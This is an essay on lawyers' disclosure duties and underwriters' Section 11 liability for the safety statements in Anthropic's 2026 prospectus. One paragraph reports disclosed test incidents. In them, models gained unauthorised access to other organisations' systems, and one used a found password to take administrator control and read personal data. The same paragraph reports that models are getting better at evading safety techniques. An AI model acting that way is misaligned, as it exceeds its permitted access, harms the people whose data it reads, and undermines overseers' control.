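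Some states require more disclosure and others allow less. Florida requires a lawyer to disclose what is necessary to prevent a death or serious injury. New Jersey requires it when the client is about to do something criminal, illegal or fraudulent that is likely to cause one. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, only permits disclosure, and only to prevent a criminal act. Releasing a carelessly tested app may well not be a crime, in which case a lawyer there would have to keep quiet or resign.

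The SEC's rules don't fill this gap. They let a lawyer report only certain violations to the SEC, mainly those involving substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. The lawyer's duty to report violations within the company may reach further than it seems, because it covers breaches of directors' duties. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. A securities lawyer who found that an AI company's board never heard about safety tests might have a similar breach to report. No court seems to have ruled on such a breach at an AI company.

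In-house lawyers have the most to lose from dropping a client because, unlike outside firms, they have only one. Roger Balla was the chief lawyer of Gambro, an Illinois seller of kidney dialysis equipment. In 1985 he told its president that he would do whatever was necessary to stop the sale of filters that didn't meet federal standards. Gambro fired him. He then reported the filters to the regulator, which seized them. Illinois's highest court ruled in 1991 that he couldn't sue for wrongful dismissal. It reasoned that his professional duties obliged him to report anyway, and that employers might be less frank with their lawyers if such suits were possible.

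California allows some of these suits, but only if the lawyer can prove the case without breaching the client's confidence. A lawyer who discloses too much can also lose their licence to practise, a risk the three researchers OpenAI dismissed didn't face. The SEC's whistleblower programme usually won't pay a lawyer for a client's secrets unless the professional rules allowed the disclosure.

A legislature that wants lawyers to warn about unsafe AI releases should start by protecting those who do. It could let them disclose a release to a named regulator when it creates a substantial risk of mass casualties, even if no crime is involved, and give them the same right as engineers to sue if they are dismissed for it. Requiring disclosure would go too far at this stage, because most lawyers can't judge whether a test result is alarming.

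### The banks behind Anthropic's offering

Anthropic applied on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. The application named 22 underwriters, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that the SEC had declared the registration effective. The company was selling about 956 million of the 980 million shares offered, and existing stockholders were selling the rest. At $83 a share, the sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

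Section 11, the law under which the rating agencies refused to accept liability in 2010, now applies to that prospectus. The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not passed on its accuracy, so private parties had to check it. The auditor is liable only for the accounts it certified. Unless another expert formally vouched for the passages about safety, the underwriters must show that they reasonably investigated those passages themselves.

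Courts have enforced this duty. The underwriters in the *BarChris* bowling alley case lost because they, like the auditor, accepted management's answers without checking them. When the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed in 2002, the banks that had sold its bonds argued that they had relied on the audited accounts. In 2004 a judge refused to rule for the banks without a trial, because a jury might decide that warning signs should have made them investigate further. The banks settled for about $6 billion.

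Anthropic disclosed many safety problems that investors could look into before its share offering. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the company said that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that one had used a password it found to take administrator control and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals of their own. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned that its models are getting better at evading some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment (whether their behaviour matches what their makers intend) "may decline as a result".

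Disclosing that these incidents had already happened was more honest and legally safer than presenting them as hypothetical risks. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for describing misuse of its data as only a possibility when Cambridge Analytica had already misused it.

One passage of the prospectus changed during the offering. On 2 November Anthropic added that it might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration of its research. Three days later METR published its assessment of that acceleration. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The sequence doesn't show why the wording changed, but METR's redacted report was the sort of warning that should have led a careful bank to ask for the full version. Section 11 applies to a prospectus as it stood when the registration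 took effect, so the final wording is what counts.

Other passages would be very hard to sue over. Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that this is brief, in the passive voice, and plays down the danger. But the statement is true however great the danger is, because people have raised those concerns. After *Omnicare*, sincere opinions about safety are also hard to challenge in court.

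### Whose losses count

Under Section 11, buyers can recover the fall in value below the offering price. If Anthropic's shares fell $33 below that price, to $50, because a safety statement turned out to be false, the loss on 980 million shares would be about $32 billion. An underwriter normally can't owe more than the price of the shares it sold. If its commission were 1 per cent of that price, it would lose money on average once the chance of paying the maximum passed 1 per cent. The company usually pays first, and it normally promises to cover its underwriters' losses, though courts may refuse to enforce that promise. The underwriters' own money is mainly at risk if the company fails.

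The remedy is narrow. The shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Someone who bought at that price and later sold at $83 would lose $14.17 a share and recover nothing under Section 11, even if the prospectus was false.

| What happens | What buyers of the shares can claim under Section 11 | What people hurt by the model can claim under Section 11 |
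|---|---|---|
| The prospectus hid a known fault, and the shares fall to $50 when it comes out, though nobody is hurt | Up to $33 a share | Nothing |
| The prospectus hid the fault, and the model injures 1,000 people, but the shares stay above $83 | Nothing | Nothing |
| The prospectus described the fault fully, the model injures 1,000 people, and the shares fall to $50 | Nothing | Nothing |

People who are hurt have to rely on ordinary injury law, which gives them a claim against the developer but probably not against its banks. The last row also shows that underwriters must make sure that a company discloses a danger, but not that it fixes it, so a long list of warnings protects everyone who signed it.

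Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but not to everyone else. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". Without liability for errors, it would be another voluntary safety report. A legislature could make the developer liable to injured people for false statements in it and require an independent evaluator to check it. Banks would be poor judges of such a document because they know companies, not AI models.

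An underwriter's refusal might not have stopped a dangerous release. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the offering, according to Mowshowitz, so it could have kept training and selling models without the new money. Once the shares are on sale, the underwriters can no longer refuse, and the company can release later models without their review.
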